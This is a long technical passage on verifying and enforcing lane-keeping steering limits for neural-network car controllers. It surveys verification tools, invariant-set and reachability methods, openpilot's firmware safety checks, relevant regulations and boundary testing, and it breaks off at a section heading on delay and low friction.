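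Rounding can also make two carefully written tools give conflicting results. On the cruise-control queries, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one query must have received both results. Neither tool lost points, probably because the scoring rules allow a counterexample to miss the output limit by up to 0.0001. An error of 0.0001° in a steering band would have no practical effect on the car.

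### When the input is a camera image

A camera network receives only pixels, so an engineer can't select the tier from 0.20 to 0.40 m by setting a range for the lateral position d. Allowing every pixel to take any value would cover the tier, but it would also cover random noise and other images that no road could produce. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that few studies verify networks directly on camera images, and lists several workarounds, such as simplifying the perception network or modelling how the image forms.

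Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, modelled the camera. They simulated a straight road with three painted lines and trained a small network to estimate the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle from a 32 × 32 greyscale image. Their method, Tiler, then worked as follows:

1. It divided the offsets and angles into a grid of 960,000 tiles. At the scale the researchers suggest, each tile was about 5 mm wide and covered 0.1° of viewing angle.
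2. For each tile, it traced the patch of road that each pixel could see and recorded the darkest and brightest values in that patch.
3. It used exact search to find the highest and lowest offset and angle that the network could output for any image within those pixel ranges.
4. It compared these outputs with the true offsets and angles in the tile to get the largest possible error.

The verification required solving four optimisation problems per tile and took about 15 hours on 40 processors. It showed that the network's offset error could never exceed 12.66 units, or about 63 cm. In 99% of the tiles, the bound was at most 2.65 units, or 13 cm. Most of the 63 cm bound came from the network's own error, since sampling found errors of up to 46 cm.

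An error of 63 cm would use up most of the example car's 0.85 m of room. An error of 13 cm is close to the 10 cm that the tier table allows for, so a designer could use such a bound to set the table's margin if it held in every tile.

Yang and Rinard also varied the tile size. Smaller tiles gave tighter bounds but required solving more problems. Larger tiles made each problem harder, because more ReLUs could switch within a tile. Solving was fastest with tiles twice as wide as those in the main experiment.

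The same approach could check a steering band. At 20 m/s, a drift of 0.1–0.5 m/s corresponds to a heading of about 0.3–1.4°, so the tier from 0.20 to 0.40 m would need about 520 tiles of the original size. With two queries per tile, at the average speed of the 2019 experiment, the check would take roughly ten minutes on one processor. But the proof would hold only for a road that looks exactly like the model. Shadows, worn paint, rain and other cars would each need their own variables, and each variable would multiply the number of tiles.

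### Learning to recognise the tier

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried to avoid modelling the camera. They studied an Audi network that calculates the next waypoint and orientation from camera images, as a backup for the main system. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left".

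A second, small network, trained on labelled images, defines "the road bends to the right". This input characteriser takes the values of neurons near the end of the Audi network and outputs yes or no. The tool then searches for neuron values that make the characteriser output yes and the Audi network output a forbidden waypoint. It analyses only the last few layers, so the millions of neurons and pixels before them don't slow it down.

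If the verification tool can assign any values to the neurons, it finds violations that no real image would cause. Cheng and colleagues therefore restricted the search to the ranges recorded on training images from a section of the German A9 motorway. If a neuron's value had always been between −0.1 and 0.6, they assumed in the proof that it would stay there. A monitor in the car has to check this assumption and warn when a value falls outside its range. Separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose, so they sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons.

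The researchers proved the statement about steering far to the left. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends to the right, and suspected that a fault in the network itself was the reason. For some other properties, such as whether there was traffic in the next lane, the characteriser did little better than chance. A network trained to output a waypoint tends to lose, by its last layers, information that it doesn't need for the waypoint.

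Lane position should be easier to recognise than traffic, because steering depends on it. A designer could train a characteriser for "0.20–0.40 m from the edge and drifting outwards" and check that the steering output stays within the band of −1.20° to −0.44°. But the proof does not cover any image from that tier that the characteriser fails to recognise. Cheng and colleagues therefore claim only a statistical guarantee when the characteriser is imperfect.

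### Stable steering and correct steering

SDLV, a 2021 method for verifying steering angles, performed a narrower check, searching the neighbourhood of a given camera image for small changes that would cause an incorrect steering decision. This can expose a fragile network, but stability around one image doesn't prove that the steering is right. A network that steers +0.30° for every image near the chosen one is stable there but still violates the band if the car is 0.30 m from the edge and drifting outwards at 0.5 m/s.

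A more recent approach uses a second network to generate the images. In the taxiing benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a generator turns the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers describing the surroundings into an image, and the controller steers from that image. The generator and controller together form one network with four inputs, so a verification tool can search over position and heading directly. The permitted output also changes with the state, as in a graded steering band. Nine tools settled all 60 queries, with 59 proofs and one counterexample, although one of the nine was SobolBox. The generator is the weak point because a real camera may produce images that the generator never would.

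Ghalan and colleagues take images from a simulated lap and use CROWN to find how far a visual disturbance could move the steering. They blend each clear image with a disturbed one, using a single number to set the strength of the disturbance from none to full. The result covers every strength in that range, and because only one number varies, the basic form of CROWN is enough.

The check covers one position for every eight control steps, so the positions between the checked ones remain unproved. The bound measures only how far a disturbance can shift the steering from the network's output on the clear image, so an engineer checking a band has to add this shift to that output. If the network steers −0.60° on the clear image and the disturbance can shift this by 0.20°, the output could reach −0.40°, outside the limit of −0.44°.

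### What a clamp makes unnecessary

If a clamp keeps the steering command within the band, the engineer doesn't need to prove that the network itself obeys the band. For a large camera network, a clamp may be the only practical way to guarantee the limit. The clamp needs the car's lane position from another source, because a network that outputs only a steering angle doesn't provide it.

A proof about the network still has some value alongside a clamp. If the network provably obeys its band throughout a tier, the clamp will never change the network's commands there as long as the car selects the right tier. Even if the tool proves only that the network never steers further outwards than −0.30°, the clamp will never correct it by more than 0.14° at that end of the band.

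Showing that the bands themselves keep the car in its lane requires a closed-loop proof, which includes the car's motion. Neither the clamp nor the proof that the network obeys its bands is enough.

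## Verifying that the car stays in its lane

In the worked example, a car can obey its steering bands throughout and still leave its lane. No check on the network alone can find this fault. Suppose the car is parallel to the right edge of the lane and 0.20 m from it, and the network steers 1.20° inwards, which every tier permits. After 0.66 seconds the car reaches the middle of the lane, moving left at almost 2 m/s. The left edge is now nearer, but at this drift the rules only forbid steering towards it, so the network may hold the wheels straight. By the time the car is 0.40 m from the left edge, it needs 0.65 m to stop drifting, so it crosses the line by 0.25 m even with a full correction.

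A proof that rules out such paths has to combine a vehicle model with bounds on the effects the model leaves out, such as wind, sensor error and delay. It also has to cover all later times, because this car could still have been kept in its lane for the first three quarters of a second.

### Checking one step at a time

An invariant set is a set of states that the car can't leave. If the designer can find one that lies inside the lane, they only have to prove that every permitted command, from every state in the set, keeps the car in the set for one more step. Induction then extends the proof to the rest of the journey, as in the cross-wind example.

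For the example car, the designer could propose the set of all states in which the car moves sideways at no more than 0.5 m/s in either direction and the margin h, the room left after a full correction, is at least zero at both edges. The path above immediately leaves this set, because nothing stops the car from gaining speed as it moves inwards. The designer can fix this by forbidding inward steering once the car's inward speed reaches 0.2 m/s. With ten updates a second, the car can gain at most another 0.3 m/s before the next update, so it never exceeds 0.5 m/s.

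The check also reveals a gap in the last tier, which requires −1.20° "until the car moves inwards" but sets no limit after that. A car 1 cm from the edge and moving inwards at 0.05 m/s could then steer 1.20° outwards. By the next update it would be on the line and drifting outwards at 0.25 m/s, and it would cross by 1 cm even with a full correction. The last tier therefore has to forbid outward steering even when the car is moving inwards.

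With both repairs, and with the drift cap acting at 0.37 m/s as calculated earlier, the set passes if the steering responds instantly. The table shows the worst state in each tier:

| Distance and drift at the start | Furthest outward steering permitted | Margin at the start | Margin 0.1 s later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 m, 0.5 m/s | 0° | 0.358 m | 0.308 m |
| 0.20 m, 0.5 m/s | −0.44° | 0.158 m | 0.130 m |
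| 0.10 m, 0.5 m/s | −0.92° | 0.058 m | 0.049 m |
| 0.042 m, 0.5 m/s | −1.20° | 0 m | 0 m |

The last row has no margin, so even a light crosswind invalidates it unless the designer has reserved some steering authority for corrections. A steering delay also invalidates it, because the next state then depends on the current wheel angle. The designer must then add that angle as a state variable and find a new set.

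The single step is easy to check here because the model has two variables and a formula for the margin. For a larger model, someone has to find a suitable set first, and there may be no formula for it.

### Computing the recoverable set

A computer can search for the set instead. The recoverable set is the natural choice, but it gives a weaker guarantee than the set above, because only some of the permitted steering has to keep the car in its lane. A designer can use it to find the states from which the car can no longer stay in its lane, or to choose bands that exclude the commands leading to those states.

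Li and colleagues computed such sets for a car 5 m long and 2 m wide in a 3.5 m lane, travelling at 6 m/s. The state consists of the sideways positions of the car's rear and front ends, each of which has 0.75 m of room on either side. Li and colleagues divided these positions into a grid of 32 × 32 boxes and then repeated two steps:

1. For each box, they looked for one steering angle that brings every state in the box back into the remaining boxes 0.1 seconds later.
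2. They divided boxes that had no such angle into smaller ones where possible, and otherwise discarded them.

Discarding a box can leave a neighbouring box with no steering angle that keeps the car within the remaining boxes, so the procedure repeats until a round removes no boxes. This took 27 rounds with steering limited to ±5° but only one with ±20°, because the recoverable set then filled the whole safe region.

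In *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026) repeated the lane-keeping problem with limits of ±5° and ±10°. They also identified boxes from which no steering can keep the car in its lane. An undecided strip separates these boxes from the recoverable ones, and it shrinks as the boxes get smaller.

The bicycle model explains how the steering limit changes the set. Let L be the car's length, which this model uses as its wheelbase, T the tangent of the steering limit and θ the heading in radians. If θ is less than T, a full correction stops the front end's outward movement at once. Otherwise the front end travels another

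L(θ − T)²/(2T)

before it stops. With a limit of ±5°, a car that points 10° outwards therefore needs 22 cm of room at the front, but with ±10° it needs none. Integrating this over the safe region gives a recoverable share of about 83% for ±5° and 97% for ±10°. The lost states lie in two corners, where the car is steeply angled and its front end is close to the edge. The steepest heading that fits in the region is 17°, which explains why nothing is lost at ±20°. A computed set comes out slightly smaller than these figures, because the procedure discards boxes that are only partly recoverable.

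The newer method, by Ye and colleagues, is much faster. Li and colleagues solved 5,478 optimisation problems for the ±5° set, at about 0.08 seconds each, or about seven minutes in total. Ye and colleagues needed 0.35 seconds at the same resolution, and 3.8 seconds with boxes 1.5 mm wide. For each box, they enclose the car's next position between bounds that change linearly with the steering angle. As the angle varies, the next position can start or stop fitting inside the remaining boxes only when a bound crosses a grid line, so it is enough to test one angle between each pair of consecutive crossings. A graphics processor can test many boxes at once.

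As with the queries about a network, each extra state variable multiplies the work, from about a thousand boxes for two variables to a million for four. Neither study includes wind or sensor error. Both replace the vehicle model with a small neural network, and the guarantee applies to that network. Li and colleagues leave the difference between this network and the bicycle model to future work.

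### Following every trajectory

Reachability analysis can verify lane keeping without an invariant set. It starts with a set of possible states, encloses everything the network could output for them, and then encloses everywhere the car could go. It repeats this for each time step. If none of the enclosures of the car's position touches the lane edge, no trajectory from the starting set does.

The result covers only the period the tool has analysed, and the enclosures tend to grow over time. Suppose a network always decelerates a drift of w m/s at 2w m/s², so that each 0.1-second step removes a fifth of the drift. Drifts between 0 and 0.5 m/s then shrink to between 0 and 0.4 m/s. A tool that bounds the network's output without tracking how it depends on the drift gives only a deceleration between 0 and 1 m/s². It has to allow for a car that drifts at 0.5 m/s without slowing, and for one that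 isn't drifting but accelerates inwards at 1 m/s², so its range grows to between −0.1 and 0.5 m/s. After ten steps the true range is 0.05 m/s wide, while the tool's is 3.1 m/s wide and includes drifts that would take the car out of its lane.

The same remedies apply as when checking a network alone. Better tools record how the output depends on the state, or split the set of starting states into small pieces.

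### A racing car in a hallway

In *Case Study*, an early paper, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) explored the limits of this approach with a real sensor. They trained networks to steer a small racing car around a square of hallways at up to about 2.4 m/s. The car sensed the walls with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but the networks received only 21, 41 or 61 of them. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons and output a steering angle of up to 15° either way.

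The researchers wanted to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm wide strip would stay at least 0.3 m from both walls for seven seconds, which is long enough to take one corner. Their tool, Verisig, rewrites the network as the same type of mathematical system as the car model, so one reachability program can analyze both together.

Verisig proved this for ten of the twelve networks that used 21 rays. It had to split the starting strip into pieces 0.5 cm wide or smaller, and each piece took between one and six hours on average. Of the four larger set-ups, it succeeded only on the smaller network with 41 rays, though the researchers stopped the runs for two of its 100 pieces after 24 hours.

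The network accounted for only about a tenth of the computing time. Much of the difficulty came from the LiDAR. Near a corner, a slight shift in the car's position can change which wall a ray hits, and the tool has to follow every possibility. The number of possibilities can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

Then the team drove the twelve 21-ray networks on the real car, with ten runs for each network in two versions of the hallway:

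| | Safe runs with most reflective surfaces covered | Safe runs in the unchanged hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Ten verified networks | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two unverified networks | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

One verified network crashed in all ten runs in the unchanged hallway. The proof assumed that shiny surfaces never reflect a laser beam away from the sensor. When a surface does reflect a beam away, the car measures open space where there is a wall.

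Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is associated with safe behaviour when the hallway resembles the model. But the two unverified networks did just as well under those conditions, so the runs don't show that verified networks are safer. The training method made a clearer difference. In the unchanged hallway, networks trained with the TD3 algorithm completed 50 of 60 runs safely, while those trained with its predecessor, DDPG, completed 22.

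### Splitting the proof into contracts

To cover routes longer than seven seconds of driving, *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) divides a simulated track into five kinds of segment: straight, left, right, sharp left and sharp right. Each kind has its own trained network, and each segment has an entry region and an exit region.

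Reachability analysis then only has to show, for each kind of segment, that a car starting anywhere in the entry region reaches the exit region without touching a wall. If every exit region also leads into the entry region of every kind of segment, the car can safely drive any sequence of segments. The reachability error no longer builds up over the whole track, because the analysis of each segment starts from a known region.

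Another network chooses which of the five steering networks to use, and it can choose wrongly. Before a sharp turn, for example, the corner may be out of LiDAR range, so the turn looks like a straight. The proof therefore has to cover all the networks working together, including stretches where the wrong one is steering.

A designer can divide a car's control system in a similar way. The bands in the worked example assume a speed near 20 m/s, but the lane-keeping controller doesn't set the speed. Under a contract, the cruise controller guarantees a range of speeds, and the lane-keeping proof assumes that range. CoCoSaFe (2025) uses contracts to separate cruise control from lane keeping and checks the controllers' code against invariant sets.

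The contract needs a minimum speed as well as a maximum. At 15 m/s, the steering angles for 20 m/s correct too weakly, so the car can cross the line even though neither controller is faulty.

Lane keeping can also affect the cruise controller, for instance by using tyre grip needed for braking. Each proof then relies on the other, which could make the argument circular. The designer avoids this by proving that if both guarantees hold at one time step, each controller maintains its own guarantee at the next.

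### Proving safety for unlimited time

A theorem prover can work with symbols instead of numbers, so one proof can cover every speed, braking strength and reaction time within stated conditions. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives such a proof for highway braking in the ABZ 2025 case study, a shared challenge for researchers in formal methods. The controlled car stays in one lane and must not hit the car ahead or be hit by one behind.

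The proof uses differential dynamic logic, which describes programs that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. Prebet and colleagues introduce it with a toy car that can set its velocity v directly and must keep its position p above zero. The controller runs at least once every T seconds. It may choose any velocity for which

p + Tv > 0

If p is 2 m and T is 0.5 seconds, the car may move backwards at any speed below 4 m/s. The proof covers every controller that satisfies this inequality, and it holds for a trip of any length because p > 0 is an invariant.

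For the highway, the inequality compares the positions where the two cars would stop. Suppose both travel at 20 m/s, the car ahead may brake at up to 8 m/s², and the controlled car can count on only 5 m/s². The car ahead can stop in 25 m, but the controlled car may need 40 m, so the gap must exceed 15 m. If the controller may coast for another second before its next decision, the gap must exceed 35 m. When a chosen acceleration fails this test, the car must brake.

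The condition has the same shape as the margin at a lane edge. Applied to the worked example, it would permit an outward acceleration a for the next T seconds if

h − (1 + a/A)(wT + ½aT²) ≥ 0

as long as the car is still drifting outwards at the end of that time. At 0.20 m from the edge and a drift of 0.5 m/s, this allows even 1.20° of outward steering for a tenth of a second, and 2.8 cm of margin remains. The tier table demands −0.44° in the same state. A limit taken straight from such a proof therefore acts about as late as safety allows, so the designer still needs bands or a barrier condition to get gentle corrections.

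Theorem proving requires a person who can write the right model and invariant. With those written, the computer checked each of the main highway proofs in under half a minute. The published proof does not cover steering or lane changes.

### From the proof to a network specification

A proof about permitted commands doesn't show that a particular network gives them. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer developed a method, VerSAILLE, that turns the proof into a statement about the network. As Prebet and colleagues describe it, the statement has two parts taken from the proof. The invariant says which states matter, and the condition on the controller says what the network may do there. For the toy car, the specification is

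if p > 0, then p + T × (the network's output) > 0

If a solver proves this statement, the safety proof applies to the network without any time limit. In the lane example, the first part of the statement would be h ≥ 0 and the second would be the condition given above for a. Most solvers can't handle the highway and lane conditions, which are nonlinear, so Teuber and colleagues built NCubeV, which can.

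Prebet and colleagues used this method on a network they had trained in highway-env, a driving simulator. The network could brake, coast or accelerate. In 3.6 hours, NCubeV found about 14,900 regions of states where the network chose an unsafe action. Starting the simulator from one state in each region produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all avoidable by braking in time, and 3,593 crashes when the car ahead braked hard.

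A second network, trained with more emergency braking in the simulated traffic, drove 1,000 test runs behind hard-braking cars without a crash. NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions, which led to 8,713 crashes behind hard-braking cars. The test runs missed these crashes because they had not started in those regions.

### Differences between the specification and the simulator

Some of these failures began with the simulator, whose behaviour differed from the written specification in several ways:

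- "Brake" didn't always mean brake. In the default settings, this action lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s gets a new target of 15 m/s, so it speeds up. The researchers had to change this setting before they could train a network that matched their model.
- The simulated car always braked at full strength, although the specification allows for weaker brakes.
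- Cars ahead rarely braked hard, so the first network had little chance to learn what to do when they did.

The proof also supplied a monitor that checks each action against the condition during driving and brakes if the action fails. The researchers tested it with the first network behind a hard-braking car, starting only from states where a crash was still avoidable. The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without the monitor and in none with it. A variant that picks the network's highest-ranked safe action instead of always braking also prevented every crash and scored equally well on the simulator's measure of driving performance.

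### Where the model and the road differ

A simulator with coarse time steps can produce results that contradict a correct proof. In the highway study, some simulated cars crashed even though they braked as hard as the proof required, and these crashes disappeared when the simulator used finer steps. The same error can occur with the example car. If the car starts 0.05 m from the edge and drifts toward it at 0.5 m/s, a full correction stops it after 0.042 m. A simulator that moves the car at its old speed for each 0.1-second step calculates 0.07 m, which wrongly puts the car over the line. A simulator that updates the speed first calculates 0.02 m, so it would miss a real crossing if the car started 0.03 m from the edge. An engineer can detect both errors by repeating the run with a step ten times shorter.

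Real software also updates in time steps, which caused Borquez and colleagues' blimp to clip obstacles. A proof therefore has to cover the car's movement between updates as well as its position at each one.

Li and colleagues computed their recoverable sets using a model that ignores tyre slip. In this model, a car with its wheels at a given angle follows the same circle at any speed, so the set would look almost the same at 20 m/s as at 6 m/s. But 10° of steering requires a lateral acceleration of 1.3 m/s² at 6 m/s and 14 m/s² at 20 m/s, and the second figure is more than ordinary tyres can provide. At 20 m/s, the set would therefore include states from which a real car slides out of its lane. The designer can avoid this by limiting the lateral acceleration in the model as well as the steering angle.

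The racing-car study provides little evidence about this problem. Its model also ignored sliding tyres, and the team simplified it further by assuming that the car always moves in the direction it points. They saw no significant loss of accuracy, but the car never went much faster than 2.4 m/s. Slow steering is a better documented cause of failure. Kopylov and colleagues put a verified safety system on a real off-road vehicle, and slow steering made it fail.

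Perception errors were the main problem in the hallway. When the LiDAR rays returned properly, over 90% were within 5 cm of the model's prediction, and a proof can allow for an error of that size. But a reflected ray can be wrong by metres. Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the corner. With those rays missing, four of the networks were safe in 24% to 83% of runs. They could not train a network that tolerated the missing rays.

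The software can check some of these assumptions while the car drives by comparing each measured movement with the range the model allows. Prebet and colleagues meant to apply their second monitor only while the traffic behaved as modelled, but the simulator departed from the model so often that this rule would have switched the protection off in most states. They instead checked only whether the current state lay inside the invariant set, and even then had to widen the speed bounds because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. On a real car, such frequent departures would mean that the bounds in the proof are too narrow, and the designer would have to widen them and redo the proof.

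## Steering limits in production cars and how they are tested

Openpilot, a driver-assistance system from the company comma, uses a learned controller to steer ordinary cars. Its steering limits depend on speed rather than lane position, so the driver is responsible for making sure the car stays in its lane.

The driving network runs on an add-on device that steers through the car's own lane-keeping interface. The panda, a microcontroller with its own firmware, sits between the device and the car. It checks each command before passing it to the CAN bus, which carries messages between the car's computers.

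### Two requirements and a time limit

In *Safety*, comma sets two main requirements. The driver must be able to take back control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. For the second requirement, comma follows ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, the international standards for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. It calculates that under their lateral limits, a car steering as hard as the system allows takes 0.9 seconds to move 1 m sideways.

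At a constant lateral acceleration a, a car takes √(2/a) seconds to move 1 m sideways. At 3 m/s², the worked example's maximum, this is 0.82 seconds. The 0.9-second figure corresponds to a constant 2.5 m/s², or to a car that takes 0.17 seconds to build up to 3 m/s². Either is possible, because comma gives only the result.

This requirement gives the driver a chance to react, but it doesn't keep the car in its lane. If the example car starts in the middle of the lane and accelerates sideways at 2.5 m/s², the driver must begin correcting at 3 m/s² within about 0.6 seconds to stay inside the line. Without any correction, after the full 0.9 seconds the car is 0.15 m over the line and moving sideways at 2.2 m/s. comma's *Limitations* warns of unexpected steering and tells drivers to be ready to correct it at all times.

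### What the firmware checks

*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* describes a firmware variable called controls_allowed, which becomes true when the driver turns on cruise control and false when the driver cancels it or brakes. The panda sends steering commands only while the variable is true and the commands are within the limits. These checks don't depend on the neural network, so users can modify it without affecting them. comma bans users from its servers if their modified versions of openpilot weaken the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive steering.

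The controller software also clamps each command before sending it to the panda. On Ford cars, the firmware's rate-of-change limits are slightly looser than the controller's, so that the firmware doesn't reject legitimate commands. If a command still breaks a limit, the firmware blocks it instead of correcting it. Qualcomm's patent application covers both blocking and correcting. Mellinger and colleagues list four options for an excessive command: ignore it, reduce it to the limit, notify the operator or switch off autonomous control.

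Blocking a bad steering command is acceptable in openpilot because comma treats doing nothing as always safe in a system that the driver supervises. The tier table can't rely on this, because a car 0.20 m from the edge and drifting outwards at 0.5 m/s needs inward steering, which blocking doesn't provide. A lane-edge limit therefore needs firmware that can issue its own steering command, which makes a firmware fault more dangerous.

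### A steering table keyed to speed

For Toyotas that accept a steering angle, openpilot's controller software has used a table that limits how far the angle may change with each command. Linear interpolation gives the values for 20 m/s:

| Speed | Change away from centre | Change back towards centre |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.30° | 0.36° |
| 20 m/s | 0.19° | 0.29° |
| 25 m/s | 0.15° | 0.26° |

These are steering-wheel angles, and the software sends 50 commands a second. A change of 0.15° per command therefore turns the steering wheel at 7.5° per second and, with the steering ratio of 13.7 that comma assumes, the front wheels at 0.55° per second. comma estimates that at 75 mph (34 m/s) this produces a lateral jerk, or rate of change of lateral acceleration, of about 2 m/s³. The bicycle model gives about 4 m/s³ for a wheelbase of 2.7 m, so comma probably allowed for a lot of understeer.

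The firmware has speed-dependent limits too. On Fords, it limits how much the curvature of the commanded path may change with each command. As speed rises from 5 to 25 m/s, this limit falls by half for increases in curvature and by a third for decreases.

The Toyota table may no longer be in use. In June 2025, *openpilot 0.9.9* introduced angle limits that keep the maximum lateral acceleration and jerk the same at every speed. They applied first to Tesla cars, and comma planned to extend them to Ford, Nissan and newer Toyota RAV4 models. The tier table works the same way if it stores lateral accelerations. *openpilot 0.11* later moved some Toyotas, including RAV4 models, to torque control, in which the software commands a turning force instead of an angle.

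A band of steering angles can't directly limit a torque command, because the angle that a given torque produces depends on the speed, the road and the driver's hands on the wheel. On a car steered by torque commands, the designer would have to apply the band to the controller's target angle and then check that the measured angle follows the target.

### Why the firmware can't use lane position

The panda reads signals from the car, such as speed, steering angle, yaw rate and pedal positions. It needs only speed to convert a limit on lateral acceleration into a limit on steering angle, but none of these signals gives the position of the lane. Speed and yaw rate can be combined over time to track how the car has moved from a starting point, but not to find where the car was in its lane at that point or which way the road has turned since.

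In openpilot, any estimate of lane position comes from a neural network that processes camera images. If the firmware used this estimate to choose a band, an error in the network could also loosen the limit meant to guard against such errors.

comma's driving models have not used lane lines since 2021, according to *openpilot 0.11*. A network on the device still predicts lane lines and road edges, but only for display. A lane-edge limit would therefore need a separate lane detector, plus a check on that detector's output that is simple enough to run in the firmware.

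### Regulations and standards

UN Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, and UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Criticality Metrics' *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)*, a reference page on measuring driving risk, attributes a lateral jerk value of 0.5 g/s, or 4.9 m/s³, to Regulation 79. It also cites ISO 11270 for other upper bounds.

Paragraph 5.3.7.1.2 of Regulation 171 limits lateral acceleration. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for the approval of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system in Europe, treats 3 m/s² as the regulatory threshold.

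Both figures come from secondary sources, so a designer has to take the exact limits from the current official texts, along with the rules on how to measure jerk and which kinds of steering each limit covers. A separate standard, ISO 17361, uses lane position to define warning zones for lane departure, but the driver still does the steering.

A jerk limit of 4.9 m/s³ would greatly change the worked example, which assumes that the front wheels can turn at 5° per second. At 20 m/s, this produces a jerk of 12.5 m/s³. The table shows what happens when the example car enters the 0.20–0.40 m tier at a drift of 0.5 m/s and has to change its steering from +0.52° to −0.44°:

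| Limit on steering speed | Time until the wheels comply | Distance moved towards the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 5° per second at the front wheels | 0.19 s | 0.11 m |
| Jerk of 4.9 m/s³ | 0.49 s | 0.30 m |
| openpilot's Toyota table | 1.1 s | 0.8 m |

With the jerk limit, the correction would have to begin about 0.70 m from the edge instead of 0.40 m, even without measurement error. That would leave the car only 0.15 m of free movement on each side of the lane's centre. With the Toyota table, the correction would need almost all of the 0.85 m available on each side.

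The designer could instead allow less outward steering in the outermost tier, so that the wheels do not have to turn as far. If that tier allowed no outward steering, the car would comply with the jerk limit in 0.22 seconds and move only 0.10 m. But the network could then never steer towards the nearer edge, even from just beside the middle of the lane.

A low limit on the steering rate protects the driver from a sudden swerve by the network, but it also delays the correction at the lane edge. To get both protection and a quick correction, a designer needs to let the enforcing code steer towards the lane centre faster than the network may steer away from it, if the regulations permit this.

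### What developers claim about learned systems

Tesla argues that its neural network is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" because it learns to drive from human examples and chooses its path by continuous probabilistic optimisation. Tesla asks for five exemptions from Regulation 171, including one from the lateral acceleration limit. It says many of the regulation's restrictions prevent the system from taking safe and intuitive actions.

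Openpilot is evidence against the first part of this argument. Its network also learns to drive end to end, and comma uses fixed rules to limit the lateral acceleration and jerk the network can command, including on Tesla cars. A learned controller and a deterministic limit can therefore work together. But this doesn't show whether such a limit would make Full Self-Driving worse in sharp turns or evasive manoeuvres.

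To support the exemption, Tesla reports that its system has 55–75% fewer events with a lateral acceleration of at least 3 m/s² than Teslas driven manually with active safety features. Tesla breaks the results down by road type, but not by traffic, weather, time of day or difficulty of the situation. It acknowledges that drivers may choose when to use the system based on these conditions, and describes the results as observational.

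Tesla also reports no collisions caused by the system's performance in 793,000 miles of driving by its engineering fleet in Europe. If no collisions occur in n miles, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence, which here is one collision per 264,000 miles. The system passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests on fixed routes in six European cities. Tesla classed none of the roughly 77 failures as safety-critical.

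These figures describe the complete system, so they can't show how much any limit on the network's output contributes. Tesla lists "context-aware system limits" among the system's safety measures but doesn't explain there what the limits restrict or whether they run separately from the network.

comma gives a much clearer account of its independent checks, and anyone can inspect the code. Its documents explain how the firmware works and how comma tests it, but they don't report how often it blocks a command on the road or how many dangerous manoeuvres it has prevented.

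### Testing each tier at its borders

Mistakes in the code that enforces steering limits are most likely to appear at its thresholds, so in *openpilot 0.11* the company comma replaced exhaustive safety tests with tests around those thresholds. This cut testing time by 31%.

For the tier at 0.20–0.40 m with a drift of 0.1–0.5 m/s, an engineer could test these values:

| Quantity | Test values |
|---|---|
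| Distance to edge | 0.199, 0.200, 0.201, 0.399, 0.400 and 0.401 m |
| Outward drift | 0.099, 0.100, 0.101, 0.499, 0.500 and 0.501 m/s |
| Network's output | −1.21°, −1.20°, −1.19°, −0.45°, −0.44° and −0.43° |

This gives 216 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. The engineer should take the expected results from the specification, because results copied from the code would include its mistakes. For example, at 0.399 m and a drift of 0.3 m/s, the clamp must change −0.43° to −0.44°. At 0.400 m, it must keep −0.43° unchanged, because that distance belongs to the outermost tier.

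If the designer has moved the borders to allow for delay and measurement error, the tests must use the new values. A border with hysteresis needs tests that cross it in both directions, plus a run with sensor noise to check for chattering. A limit that follows a straight line or a curve also needs tests between its end points.

comma keeps its safety code in a library called *opendbc*, with separate unit tests for each supported car variant, and requires these tests to run every line of the code. But a test can run a line without detecting a wrong number in it. Mutation testing looks for such gaps by changing the code and checking that at least one test fails. If the change replaces "less than 0.40" with "at most 0.40", only a test at exactly 0.400 m can detect it. comma's current mutation tests take 30 seconds, down from 45 minutes with its previous tool, so developers can run them after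 every change.

Next, the engineer should simulate the car's motion from each border at the largest permitted drift. comma runs a similar test in its learned simulator, where it moves the car 1 m to one side and then lets the network recover. In the example lane, a 1 m shift from the centre puts the car over the line, so the test should also include smaller shifts that place it in each tier.

### Sensor faults

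The engineer can inject faults by changing the signals that reach the software, first in simulation and then on a closed track.

| Injected fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Lane position wrong by 0.10 m | The car stays in its lane, because the shifted borders allow for this error |
| Lane position frozen while the car drifts at 0.5 m/s | The software detects that the distance isn't shrinking by 0.05 m per update |
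| Speed reading falls to zero | The software switches to a conservative band |
| Steering-angle reading frozen | The software detects that the angle no longer matches the yaw rate |
| Corrupted or missing message | The software stops using the old value and starts the planned fallback |

Openpilot's firmware tests for Ford cars are a good model for testing the speed signal. The firmware compares two speed readings and stops allowing steering commands if they differ by more than 2 m/s. The tests cover speeds from 0 to just under 40 m/s and differences of up to 5 m/s in either direction, in steps of 0.1 m/s. Other tests corrupt a message's checksum or mark its data as unreliable.

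Faults just below the detection threshold also need testing, because the software will keep driving with them. If the example car travels at 20 m/s but uses a reading of 18 m/s, its calculated steering angles are 23% too large. A full correction then produces a lateral acceleration of 3.7 m/s² instead of 3 m/s². With a threshold of 2 m/s, this fault would go undetected.

### Delay and low friction

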